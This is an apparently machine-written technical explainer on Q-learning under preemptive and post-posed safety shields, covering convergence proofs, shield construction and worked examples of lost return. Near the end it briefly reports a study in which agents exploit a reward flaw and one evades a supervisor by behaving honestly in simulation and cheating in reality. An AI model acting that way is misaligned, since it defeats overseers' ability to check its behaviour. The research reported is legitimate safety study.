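# Q-learning under preemptive and post-posed safety shields: convergence, optimality and lost return

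## What are Q-learning and a shield?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts on an environment, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of the field's oldest and most studied algorithms, in his 1989 doctoral dissertation. The algorithm keeps a table with one number for every action in every situation and corrects an entry after each step. The people who run a system want some errors, such as a collision or an overflowing tank, never to happen. A shield is a program that stops the agent from taking actions that could break a safety rule. Engineers compute it beforehand from the rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning.

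The proof that Q-learning finds the best possible behaviour assumes that the agent tries every action in every state again and again. A shield blocks unsafe actions, so this assumption can fail when the two are combined.

### The learning problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states and, for each state s, a finite set A(s) of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward with average r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These quantities depend only on the present state and action; how the agent got there makes no difference. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If a policy collects the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is

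r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. Because the environment is random, the agent maximises the expected return.

The Q-value Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q∗(s′, b),

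where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b in A(s′). An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation, averaged over where the agent may land. Whoever knows the Q-values knows an optimal policy, since it is enough to take an action with the largest Q-value in each state.

A small MDP, invented for illustration, has γ = 0.9 and two states in which the agent must choose. In s0, "stop" ends the run with reward 6, and "go" leads to s1 with reward 0. In s1, three actions end the run. "Edge" gives reward 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a fall with reward 0. "Path" always gives 8, and "detour" always gives 5. Edge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, more than path or detour, so Q∗(s0, go) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than the 6 from stopping. The best policy therefore goes and then takes the edge,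 and it falls in one run in ten. Its expected return of 8.1 is the unshielded optimum, the highest expected return of any policy.

### The Q-learning update

The calculation just made used the probabilities and the rewards. Q-learning does without them. The agent starts with an arbitrary table Q, takes some action a in state s, observes a reward r and a next state s′, and changes a single entry:

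Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ].

The maximum again runs over the actions b available in s′, and counts as 0 if the run has ended. The expression r + γ max Q(s′, b) is a new estimate of the action's value, based on one observed step and the table's current values for the next state. The bracket is the gap between this estimate and the old entry, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the update closes. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) describes the method as a stochastic form of value iteration, which repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Q-learning uses a single sampled next state, while value iteration sums over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

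In the example, suppose the table starts with all zeros and α = 0.5. The agent goes, then takes the path and receives 8, so Q(s1, path) rises from 0 to 4. Q(s0, go) does not change on that run, because the values at s1 were still zero when it was updated. On the next run, going again produces the estimate 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and Q(s0, go) moves halfway there, to 1.8. Information about the end of a run moves back through the table one step per visit.

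### The classical convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first full proof that this procedure works. In the present notation their theorem reads as follows. Let the MDP have finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ < 1, and let the agent store Q as a table with a separate entry for every pair (s, a). Suppose that the agent updates every pair infinitely often, and that the step sizes α₁, α₂, … at the successive updates of each pair satisfy

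α₁ + α₂ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + … < ∞.

Then, with probability 1, every entry Q(s, a) converges to Q∗(s, a).

The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the table's entries can move any distance from a bad starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the random fluctuations eventually die out. With α = 1/k at the k-th update of the pair (s1, edge), the entry is the average of the k rewards seen so far, and it settles at 9. With a constant α = 0.5 it never settles, because each fall cuts the entry in half, however many runs have gone before.

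The theorem does not require the agent to act well while it learns. The table converges to the values of optimal behaviour even if the agent explores at random forever.

Watkins and Dayan base their argument on an imaginary card game. Each learning step is written on a card, and the deck of cards defines an artificial decision process in which the agent replays old steps drawn from the deck. The table after n steps holds exactly the optimal Q-values of this artificial process, which approaches the real one as the deck grows. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, and Jaakkola and colleagues replaced the card game with an argument from stochastic approximation, the theory of iterations that use noisy measurements. This argument is more useful for shields.

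F(Q) denotes the table obtained by putting Q into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If two tables Q and Q′ differ by at most d in every entry, their maxima differ by at most d in every state. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and the factor γ shrinks it, so F(Q) and F(Q′) differ by at most γd. F is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, Q∗, and each application brings any other table closer to Q∗. The Q-learning update moves an entry part of the way towards the matching entry of F(Q), plus an error whose average is zero given everything so far. Under the step-size conditions, the errors cancel out in the long run. Tsitsiklis shows that once the table stays in a box around Q∗, it must eventually stay in a smaller one, and that these boxes shrink to a point.

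Tsitsiklis's version also allows the action set to differ from state to state, an extension that Watkins and Dayan mention in a note. It lets the choice of the next action depend on past experience, which he points out the 1992 proof tacitly excluded.

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified a version of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, the first formal verification of this result for data from one continuing run. The agent follows a fixed policy, and the state-action pairs it produces must form an irreducible and aperiodic chain, meaning that every pair is reachable from every other and the visits do not follow a fixed cycle. This ensures that the agent tries every pair infinitely often, as the older condition requires. At time t, the step size for every pair is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang calls the lower limit of 2/3 an artefact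 of the proof technique.

That older condition is a problem for safety. In the example, it requires the agent to keep taking the edge for as long as it learns, falling once in every ten attempts on average. A penalty for falling does not prevent these falls. Suppose a fall deducts c points. The edge is then worth 9 − 0.1c, which is less than the path's 8 once c exceeds 10. A large enough penalty therefore changes the agent's final policy, but the agent has to fall to learn this. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a penalised agent may still choose unsafe actions after training, when it only follows its current best estimates.

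### Rules whose violation shows in finite time

Shields enforce safety specifications. A trace is an infinite record of what the agent observes and does, and a specification is a set of allowed traces. Alshiekh and colleagues call a specification a safety specification if every forbidden trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed trace. "Never fall" is a safety specification because no later behavior can undo a fall, and so is "reach the target within 30 minutes", because the agent can't meet the deadline once it has passed. "Reach the target eventually" is not, because after any finite delay the agent could still arrive.

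The standard example in this literature is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. After the controller opens or closes the inflow valve, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. This last rule covers several time steps, so the water level alone does not show whether the controller has kept it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore write their rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Standard algorithms turn a safety rule in this language into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace step by step and enters an error state when the controller breaks the rule. For the valve, the automaton counts the seconds since the last switch.

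### How to compute a shield

An automaton of this kind detects a violation only when it happens, which is too late. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and a shield can only work out when to brake if it has a model of how the car moves. The shield therefore also needs an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment that allows every behaviour the real environment can show and usually some that it cannot. In the abstraction of the tank, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The abstraction leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

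The computation then combines the safety automaton and the abstraction into a product, in which each state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. The product is used to set up a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any response that the abstraction allows. The game leaves out the probabilities of these responses. In Könighofer and colleagues' example of a drone in gusty wind, a gust that might push the drone sideways becomes a move that the environment can make at will.

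The agent wins if the play never reaches an error state. To find the states from which it can force a win, start with the set W₀ of all states that are not errors and shrink it repeatedly:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ that have at least one action after which every possible response leads into Wᵢ.

Because there are finitely many states, the shrinking eventually stops. The remaining states form the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. In a state of W, the shield permits an action exactly when all its possible outcomes are also in W.

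Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give an example with states 0, 1 and 2, where only state 2 breaks the rule. In state 1 the environment can force the game into state 2 whichever action the agent takes, so the first round of computing the winning region removes state 1. In state 0 the action "stay" keeps the game there, while "go" can lead to state 1. The winning region is therefore {0}, and the shield permits only "stay", even though moving to state 1 does not itself break the rule.

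The tank works the same way with larger numbers. Alshiekh and colleagues obtain a game with 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100.

Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, but Alechina and Logan note that the safety automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. However, Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the abstraction can leave out parts of the environment that don't affect safety, and that the computation needed for the shield does not grow with those parts.

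They also prove that the resulting shield is correct and minimally interfering. Correctness means that as long as the environment stays within the abstraction, the agent never breaks the rule and never runs out of permitted actions. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won for the agent and the guarantee no longer holds, a choice that Alechina and Logan call debatable. Minimal interference means that for every blocked action there is some MDP, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which taking that action leads to a violation with positive probability no matter what the agent does afterwards. The agent's actual MDP may be a different one, in which the blocked action is safe.

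### Before the choice or after it

At each step, a preemptive shield gives the agent the set of permitted actions to choose from. Current software represents this set as a mask, a list of yes-or-no values with one entry per action. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) wraps the environment so that the learner receives this mask at every step. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that accept such a mask.

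A post-posed shield sits between the agent and the environment. The agent proposes any action, and the shield passes it on unchanged if it is permitted or replaces it with a permitted one if it is not. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the substitute is arbitrary but fixed. Alternatively, the agent may submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first permitted one. A post-posed shield works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, the learner's table then includes entries for actions that are never executed, and how to update those entries is a separate question.

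*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) derives both shields from the maximally permissive winning strategy, which lists for every history all the actions that keep the game winnable. The preemptive shield is this list. The post-posed shield allows a proposed action if it is on the list and otherwise offers the list instead.

The word "history" matters because a shield may need memory. For example, whether the tank's valve may close now depends on when it last opened, which can't be determined from the water level. The information the shield keeps about the past is called the shield state. Cano and colleagues show that enforcing a limit on the k-th rate of change of position, such as speed or acceleration, requires remembering exactly the last k positions. Because the allowed actions can depend on the shield state, Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner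 sees it along with the state of the environment. Together, the two form the state of a larger MDP, the shielded MDP, on which Q-learning runs.

### The example under two shields

The rule for the invented MDP is "never fall". Suppose first that the abstraction records exactly which outcomes are possible, so that the edge can end in a fall but the path and the detour cannot. The fall is an error state, so the shield blocks the edge in s1 and permits the other two actions. It would do the same if the probability of falling were one in a million, since the game contains no probabilities. State s1 is in the winning region, so the shield also permits "go" in s0, and the best permitted return is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. This is also the safe optimum, the highest return of any policy that is certain never to fall.

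Now suppose the abstraction is coarser. Its builder knew that the ground near the edge is dangerous but not how far the danger extends, and so allowed for a fall from the path as well. The abstraction is still legitimate because it includes everything that can really happen. The shield computed from it blocks both the edge and the path, which leaves only the detour, so going is now worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

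| Shield | Permitted in s1 | Value of "go" in s0 | Best choice in s0 | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | edge, path, detour | 8.1 | go | 8.1 |
| Exact | path, detour | 7.2 | go | 7.2 |
| Coarse | detour | 4.5 | stop | 6 |

The third column shows the value Q-learning would find for "go" in each case, provided that its guarantee carries over to the permitted actions. The shielded optimum is the best return attainable under a shield. It is 7.2 for the exact shield and 6 for the coarse one. Excluding the real danger lowers the best return by 0.9, and excluding the imaginary one lowers it by a further 1.2. The coarse shield also changes what the agent does in s0, even though it blocks nothing there. It leaves only the detour available from s1, so going to s1 returns less than stopping, and the agent stops in s0 although a safe path worth 7.2 exists.

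## What does Q-learning converge to when the shield removes actions beforehand?

Under a preemptive shield, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values of a smaller decision problem in which the blocked actions do not exist. An agent that follows those values achieves the shielded optimum, the best return any permitted policy can reach. The proof follows almost directly from the classical convergence theorem. However, the result depends on how the program computes the maximum in the update, and a common way of adding a mask to Q-learning computes it incorrectly.

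### The shielded MDP

The construction comes from the 2017 preprint of Alshiekh and colleagues. (The version that Alshiekh and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2018 covers only the post-posed shield.) A state of the shielded MDP is a pair x = (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the shield state. In each pair the agent has only the permitted actions, a set written A′(x) here. Suppose it takes one of them, a. The environment then moves to s′ with the same probability as before, and the shield state moves to δ(q, f(s), a), where f(s) is the part of s that the shield observes and δ is the shield's own update rule. In symbols,

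p′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, f(s), a), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is still r(s, a).

When the water tank holds 50 litres, the shield permits only "open" if the valve opened one second ago, but both settings if it opened ten seconds ago. These two situations have the same water level but are different states in the shielded MDP. When the agent keeps the valve open, the level changes as it would without a shield, and the shield's count of seconds goes up by one.

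This is an ordinary MDP. There are finitely many pairs, the next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, and the set of permitted actions depends only on the present pair. The probabilities still add up to 1 because the construction deletes whole actions, not single outcomes. Deleting the fall but keeping the edge would leave a total probability of 0.9, and rescaling it to 1 would describe an edge with no risk of falling. Some states have fewer actions than others, but the standard definition of an MDP lets each state have its own set of actions, as Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*.

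Pairing each MDP state with a shield state makes the table larger, because a shield can have many states and each one adds entries for the agent to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that the agent can ignore the shield state when the rule concerns only what holds at each single moment, as "never fall" does, and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction. In the invented example, the shielded MDP therefore has the same states s0 and s1 as the original, with fewer actions in s1.

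### Why Q-learning converges on it

Alshiekh and colleagues argue in one sentence that because the product is a standard MDP, any algorithm that converges on standard MDPs converges on this one. That is correct, but it leaves out the short steps that show what the algorithm has to compute.

The optimality equation of the shielded MDP is

Q†(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ p′(x′ | x, a) · max Q†(x′, b),

where the maximum runs over the actions b in A′(x′) only. The equation has one line for each pair x and each permitted action a, and blocked actions appear nowhere in it. Let F†(Q) be the table obtained by putting Q into the right-hand side.

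*The maximum.* Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two tables that differ by at most d in every entry, and let b₁ be the best permitted action in x′ according to Q₁. Then

max Q₁(x′, b) = Q₁(x′, b₁) ≤ Q₂(x′, b₁) + d ≤ max Q₂(x′, b) + d.

The same inequality holds with the two tables swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most d. This relies on b₁ being a candidate in both maxima, which is true because the set A′(x′) does not depend on the table.

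Subtracting F†(Q₂) from F†(Q₁) cancels the rewards and leaves γ times an average of differences between maxima. Each of those differences is at most d, so F†(Q₁) and F†(Q₂) differ by at most γd in every entry. F† is therefore a contraction, like the unshielded operator, and has exactly one fixed point, Q†.

The fixed point Q† determines the shielded optimum. Let V†(x) be the largest Q†(x, b) over the permitted actions b. The shielded optimum is V† at the starting pair. If the agent takes a permitted action a in x, the expected reward plus γ times the expected V† of the next pair equals Q†(x, a), which is at most V†(x). Applying this n times shows that the expected discounted reward of the first n steps is at most V†(x) minus γⁿ times the expected V† after n steps. The last term vanishes as n grows because V† is bounded. No permitted policy can therefore earn more than V†(x) from x, even one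 that uses the whole past to decide. For a policy that always takes a permitted action with the largest Q†, these inequalities are equalities, so it earns exactly V†(x).

*The learning.* After taking a permitted action a in x and observing reward r and next pair x′, the agent performs the update

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a) ], with b in A′(x′).

Given everything so far, the quantity r + γ max Q(x′, b) equals the (x, a) entry of F†(Q) on average, so the randomness of a single step adds only zero-mean noise. The classical theorem covers this case, in the version that allows action sets to differ between states. If the rewards are bounded, the step sizes satisfy the usual two conditions, and the agent updates every permitted pair (x, a) infinitely often, the table converges to Q† with probability 1.

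The last condition is weaker than the one for unshielded learning. Once the exact shield has deleted the edge from the example, the agent only has to keep trying "go", "stop", "path" and "detour". It can explore by occasionally picking a random permitted action, and the proof doesn't require it to break the rule. It also doesn't need to visit state-action pairs that no permitted policy can reach from the start, because their values never affect what it does.

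Boutilier and colleagues prove a more general result for problems where the set of available actions in a state is random. In online advertising, for example, an advertisement may be unavailable on a given visit because its budget has run out. They show that Q-learning still converges if the update takes its maximum over the actions available on arrival in the next state, provided the distribution of the available set depends only on the current state. A preemptive shield in the shielded MDP meets this condition trivially, because the same pair of environment state and shield state always has the same set of available actions.

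### The limit and the unshielded optimum

A shield cannot raise the best attainable return. If we copy the unshielded values Q∗(s, a) into a table for the shielded MDP, ignoring the shield state, and apply F†, no entry can rise because each maximum now runs over only the permitted actions. F† also preserves order, meaning that lowering a table's entries never raises the entries of the result. Applying F† repeatedly therefore never raises an entry, and the entries converge to Q†, so Q†(x, a) ≤ Q∗(s, a) for every permitted action.

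The two optima are equal exactly when some optimal policy of the original MDP takes only permitted actions from the starting state onward. They differ in the example because the only optimal policy takes the edge. The convergence proof does not establish whether the shielded optimum is also the best that a safe agent could achieve, which depends on the shield.

### Every state needs a permitted action

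The proof compares maxima over A′(x′), which are undefined when A′(x′) is empty, so the shield must leave at least one action in every pair that the agent can reach.

A shield that checks only one step ahead can leave the agent with no allowed action. In the three-state example from Alechina and Logan, such a shield would permit "go" in state 0, because state 1 breaks no rule, and would then have to block both actions in state 1. A shield computed from the winning region avoids this because the region excludes state 1. However, Alechina and Logan note that computing the region may remove every state. In that case, no shield exists for that rule and abstraction, and the engineer has to relax the rule or build a more precise model.

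If the shield removes every action in a state, the program must still return some number for the maximum over the empty set. If it returns 0, the update treats the dead end as a run that ends with reward 0, so the dead end has the highest value whenever every other continuation has negative return. If it returns a large negative number, the agent learns to avoid the dead end, but the penalty also lowers the values of earlier states that lead there with small probability. Q-learning converges in both cases, but its limit depends on a number that the programmer picked and that appears in neither the rewards nor the safety rule.

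The usual way to ensure that the shield never removes every action is to include one that is always allowed. Boutilier and colleagues assume such an action, for example doing nothing, and don't pursue the variant in which the process ends when no action is allowed. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) train a program to change lanes on a simulated motorway, where driving straight on always counts as safe. The program must also obey a keep-right rule, but the safety rule takes priority when the two conflict.

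### A maximum over too many actions

Q-learning uses the largest Q-value of a state in two places. The agent looks for it when it chooses an action, and the update needs it for the next state. The proof requires the mask in both places, but it's natural to think of a mask as something that concerns choice. *No Prior Mask* (2023), a paper on removing redundant actions, describes masking for value-based methods with a single formula, in which the agent picks the action with the largest Q-value among the valid ones. A program that implements this formula and leaves the rest of Q-learning as it was computes

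r + γ max Q(x′, b), with b in the full set A(s′),

and so includes blocked actions in the maximum. The agent never takes those actions, so their entries never change. Whatever number the programmer put there at the start remains in the calculation forever.

Suppose the entry for the edge starts at 20 and all the others at 0. High starting values are often used to encourage exploration, because the agent tries actions that look good and their values then fall to the true level. Under a shield the agent never tries the edge, so its entry stays at 20. Each time the agent goes from s0 to s1, the update moves Q(s0, go) towards 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. With α = 0.5, Q(s0, go) rises through 9, 13.5 and 15.75 towards 18. The entries for the permitted actions in s1 are correct, but the update doesn't use them because the edge's entry is larger.

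| Shield | Maximum in the update | Limit of "go" | Choice in s0 | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | permitted actions | 7.2 | go | 7.2 |
| Exact | all actions | 18 | go | 7.2 |
| Coarse | permitted actions | 4.5 | stop | 6 |
| Coarse | all actions | 18 | go | 4.5 |

The error is harmless under the exact shield, because going is the right choice anyway, but under the coarse shield it reduces the return by a quarter. The agent goes because the value in its table is 18 for going and 6 for stopping. It then finds the edge and the path blocked, takes the detour, and earns 4.5 where stopping would have earned 6. This happens on every run in which the agent follows its table, and more training does not help.

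The faulty program still converges. In the equations, an entry that never changes has the same effect as an action that ends the run with a reward equal to that entry. The program therefore correctly solves an MDP in which s1 has an additional exit with reward 20, but the agent acts in the real environment, where the shield blocks that exit. The learned values look stable when plotted, and no safety violation occurs because the mask still restricts which actions the agent can choose. Comparing the table with actual returns reveals the error. The entry for "go" is 18, while runs that start with "go" return 4.5 on average, and no run in this example can return more than 9.

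Boutilier and colleagues give an example in which the loss repeats at every visit. In one state, the agent can stay or go to a second state, and both actions give a reward of 1/2. It returns from the second state by "up", which gives 1, or "down", which gives 0. "Up" is available only with probability p. An agent that computes its Q-values as if "up" were always available goes every time, and for p below 1/2 it gets less reward than an agent that stays. A shield that always blocks "up" corresponds to p = 0. With γ = 0.9, staying forever then has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The agent with the wrong Q-values gets 1/2 only on every other step, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, so it loses almost half of the return.

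Taking the maximum in the update over A′(x′) fixes this. In the example, the value of "go" under the coarse shield then converges to 4.5 from any starting table, because no calculation uses the entry for the edge any more. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same rule for masked value learning, with only valid actions in the new target. For a neural network that outputs one Q-value per action, *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) describes a simple implementation that lowers the outputs for invalid actions below those of all valid ones. If the program does this every time it reads the network's output, each maximum ignores the invalid actions.

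The update needs the set of actions permitted in the next state, which the usual record of a step (state, action, reward, next state) does not contain. Boutilier and colleagues add this set to the training data. Kalweit and colleagues recompute it for each stored step that the learner replays. If the shield has memory, recomputing the set also requires the stored shield state.

### When low starting values hide the error

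If the table starts at zero, the example gives the right answer even when the program has the error. Under the coarse shield, the entries for the edge and the path stay at 0 while the detour's entry rises to 5, so the maximum over all three is the detour's 5. More generally, the faulty maximum does not change the limit if, in every reachable state, no blocked entry exceeds V†, the best permitted value. This is because Q† then also satisfies the faulty equation, which has only one solution.

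In s1 under the coarse shield, V† is 5. If the edge and the path both start at 5 or less, the error doesn't change the values Q-learning converges to. If the edge starts at 6, "go" converges to 5.4 instead of 4.5, but the agent still correctly stops because stopping is worth 6. It chooses "go" only once the edge's starting value exceeds 6/0.9, about 6.67. The same code can therefore pass a test on one problem and fail on another.

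When rewards are negative and the table starts at zero, the blocked entries stay at 0 and so exceed every permitted one. If every final reward in the example were 10 lower, stopping would give −4 and the detour −5. The shielded optimum would be −4, from stopping, and going would be worth −4.5. The faulty program would value "go" at 0, so the agent would go and earn −4.5. Negative rewards are common because designers use them to make an agent hurry. In Alechina and Logan's drone demonstration, the agent receives a small negative reward for each step.

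Low starting values also give no protection when the data contain blocked actions. This happens if the agent first learns without a shield, or from recordings of another agent, and is shielded only when it acts. In the example, unshielded learning gives the edge its true value of 9 and "go" its true value of 8.1. With the coarse shield added afterwards, the agent still chooses "go", because 8.1 is more than 6, but ends up on the detour with 4.5. The Q-table is correct for an agent that may take the edge, which the shield now blocks.

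Kalweit and colleagues study this case under the name Safe Policy Extraction. In their counterexample, one branch leads either through an unsafe state to a return of 3 or along a safe path to a return of 1. Another branch leads safely to a return of 2. Q-learning without the constraint values the first branch at 3. If the constraint applies only when the agent chooses actions, the agent enters that branch, where the unsafe continuation is blocked, and gets 1. If the constraint also applies in the update, the agent gets 2.

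They also compared the two methods on the motorway task, using neural networks. Both learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps of a randomly exploring driver, over ten training runs. The program stayed in its initial lane in all runs when the constraints applied only to choosing actions, but drove close to the desired speed and broke none of the rules when they also applied to the update. The evidence comes from one simulator and one set of traffic rules, but the comparison is a fair test of including the constraints in the update, since that is how the methods differ.

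The paper's theorem covers policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and the paper leaves convergence of the Q-learning version to future work. The contraction proof above establishes that convergence when the allowed actions in each state never change. Kalweit and colleagues also use a constraint that lets them change. To limit the number of lane changes over ten seconds, their program estimates how many changes its current policy will make and derives the allowed actions from that estimate. The allowed actions then change with the Q-table, so the maximum is no longer over the same actions for two different tables, and the first step of the proof fails. A shield computed before learning starts avoids this because its allowed actions never depend on the Q-values.

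## What does Q-learning converge to when the shield replaces its actions?

If a learner under a post-posed shield credits the outcome to the action it proposed, and the shield always picks substitutes in the same way, Q-learning converges to a table with the same largest value in each state as under a preemptive shield that permits the same actions. An agent that follows this table with the shield on earns the highest return possible under the shield. Some other ways of updating the table lead to a lower return. With any of these updates, the policy may break the safety rule if the shield is switched off.

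### A blocked action as a mixture of permitted ones

As before, x = (s, q) pairs an environment state with a shield state. Let σ(b | x, a) be the probability that the shield executes b when the learner proposes a in x. If a is permitted, the shield executes it, so σ(a | x, a) = 1. If a is blocked, σ divides the probability among the permitted actions. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues assigns all the probability to a single substitute.

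The learner then faces an MDP with the same pairs x, all the actions in A(s), and

r″(x, a) = Σ σ(b | x, a) · r(x, b),

p″(x′ | x, a) = Σ σ(b | x, a) · p′(x′ | x, b),

where both sums run over the permitted actions b. If the exact shield in the example always replaces the edge with the detour, the edge is simply a second detour. It pays 5 and can't end in a fall. If the shield tossed a fair coin between path and detour, proposing the edge would be worth 6.5.

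Let Q‡ be the optimal Q-values of this MDP. The contraction argument from the preemptive case applies again, so the optimality equation has exactly one solution. A candidate for it is the table

C(x, a) = Σ σ(b | x, a) · Q†(x, b),

which gives every permitted action its preemptive value and every blocked action the average value of its substitutes. The largest entry of C in x is V†(x), the best permitted value. The permitted actions are all in the table, so the maximum is at least V†(x), and an average of numbers that are at most V†(x) cannot exceed it. Putting C into the right-hand side of the optimality equation therefore gives

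r″(x, a) + γ Σ p″(x′ | x, a) · V†(x′) = Σ σ(b | x, a) · [ r(x, b) + γ Σ p′(x′ | x, b) · V†(x′) ].

The bracket is Q†(x, b), so the expression equals C(x, a). The candidate C therefore solves the equation, so Q‡ = C and the best value in every pair is V†(x).

The choice of substitute changes only the Q-values of blocked actions. In the example, the edge's value converges to 5, 6.5 or 8, depending on what replaces it, while the path stays at 8 and "go" at 7.2. A blocked action can tie with the best permitted one only if every substitute that can replace it is optimal. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the edge, it proposes an action that would make it fall, and the shield replaces that action with the path. The agent loses no return this way as long as the shield is in place.

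The update can now safely take its maximum over all actions, because the learner also corrects the Q-values of blocked actions. If the edge's Q-value starts at 20, the learner proposes the edge, earns 5, and lowers the value. But the convergence theorem requires the learner to keep proposing the edge. These proposals never cause a fall, but each one sends the learner on the detour when it could have taken the path.

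Alshiekh and colleagues require that the probabilities σ not change over time, though they may depend on the environment's state, the shield state and the proposal. Otherwise no single MDP describes environment and shield together. If a shield replaces the edge with the path in some weeks and with the detour in others, the edge has no fixed value for Q-learning to converge to. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for safety filters, the robotics counterpart of post-posed shields. Its "filtered MDP" is the one above with a single substitute per blocked action, and it may have infinitely many states. The paper proves that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with constant probabilities and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. This generalizes the 2017 argument. The paper also adds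 a comparison with the best safe policy, and this comparison requires the filter to let every safe action through.

### Which entry should the learner update?

After the shield replaces an action, the learner knows its proposal a, the executed action b, the reward r and the next pair x′. The step is ordinary experience with b, so the learner can always use it to update Q(x, b). It is less obvious how to treat Q(x, a), and three approaches are common.

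When the shield replaces a proposed action a, the learner can make an *executed-only* update, which changes the value of the executed action and leaves the value of a as it was. If the shield never lets a through, that value stays at its initial setting, and an unmasked maximum can still select it, as in the preemptive case. Here the value also affects which actions the learner proposes, and the learner may not know which actions to mask.

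Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this update for any mechanism that changes an agent's actions. They prove that the table converges to Q∗, the values of the environment without the mechanism, provided that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A hard shield violates this condition, but a human supervisor who occasionally misses something does not. Suppose a supervisor replaces the edge with the detour nine times out of ten. The executed-only update still learns a value of 9 for the edge, since it only counts the times when the agent took it. The agent therefore keeps proposing the edge and gets an average return of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 from s1, where the path would have given 8.

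The same thing happened in their experiment. An agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and could work honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If its policy would cheat in the simulation, a supervisor aborted the real run and the agent lost 3 points. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning ended up choosing reality and trying to cheat, although honest work there would have earned 2 points. Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in this, because an agent that ignores its supervisor has no incentive to get around it. An evolutionary search that maximised total reward directly got around the supervisor by working honestly in the simulation and cheating in reality.

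The learner can instead move Q(x, a) towards r + γ max Q(x′, ·), as if a had produced the outcome. This *received-reward* update is Q-learning on the post-posed MDP, so the proof above applies. Each blocked entry converges to the average value of its substitutes, and the greedy policy, which proposes an action with the largest entry, is optimal under the shield. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that a learner that records the action before the modification treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to account for it.

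The third answer is a *punishment*, a negative number that takes the place of the reward for a.

### When a punishment misleads

In the example with its original rewards, a punishment of −1 works because the edge's entry converges to −1, far below the path's 8. If every final reward is 10 lower, as in the earlier example with negative rewards, stopping gives −4, the path −2 and the detour −5. The exact shield still blocks only the edge and replaces it with the detour. The agent's best policy is to go and take the path, for a return of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8.

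With the same punishment, the agent does much worse. The Q-value of the edge settles at −1 and that of the path at −2, so the agent keeps proposing the edge and the shield keeps executing the detour, for a reward of −5. The punishment also distorts the choice at s0, where the value of "go" becomes 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. This is higher than the −4 for stopping, so the agent goes and gets a return of −4.5.

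| Update for the blocked edge | Entry for the edge | Proposal in s1 | Value of "go" | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed-only, starting at 0 | 0 | edge | 0 | −4.5 |
| Received reward | −5 | path | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Punishment of −1 | −1 | edge | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Punishment of −3 | −3 | path | −1.8 | −1.8 |

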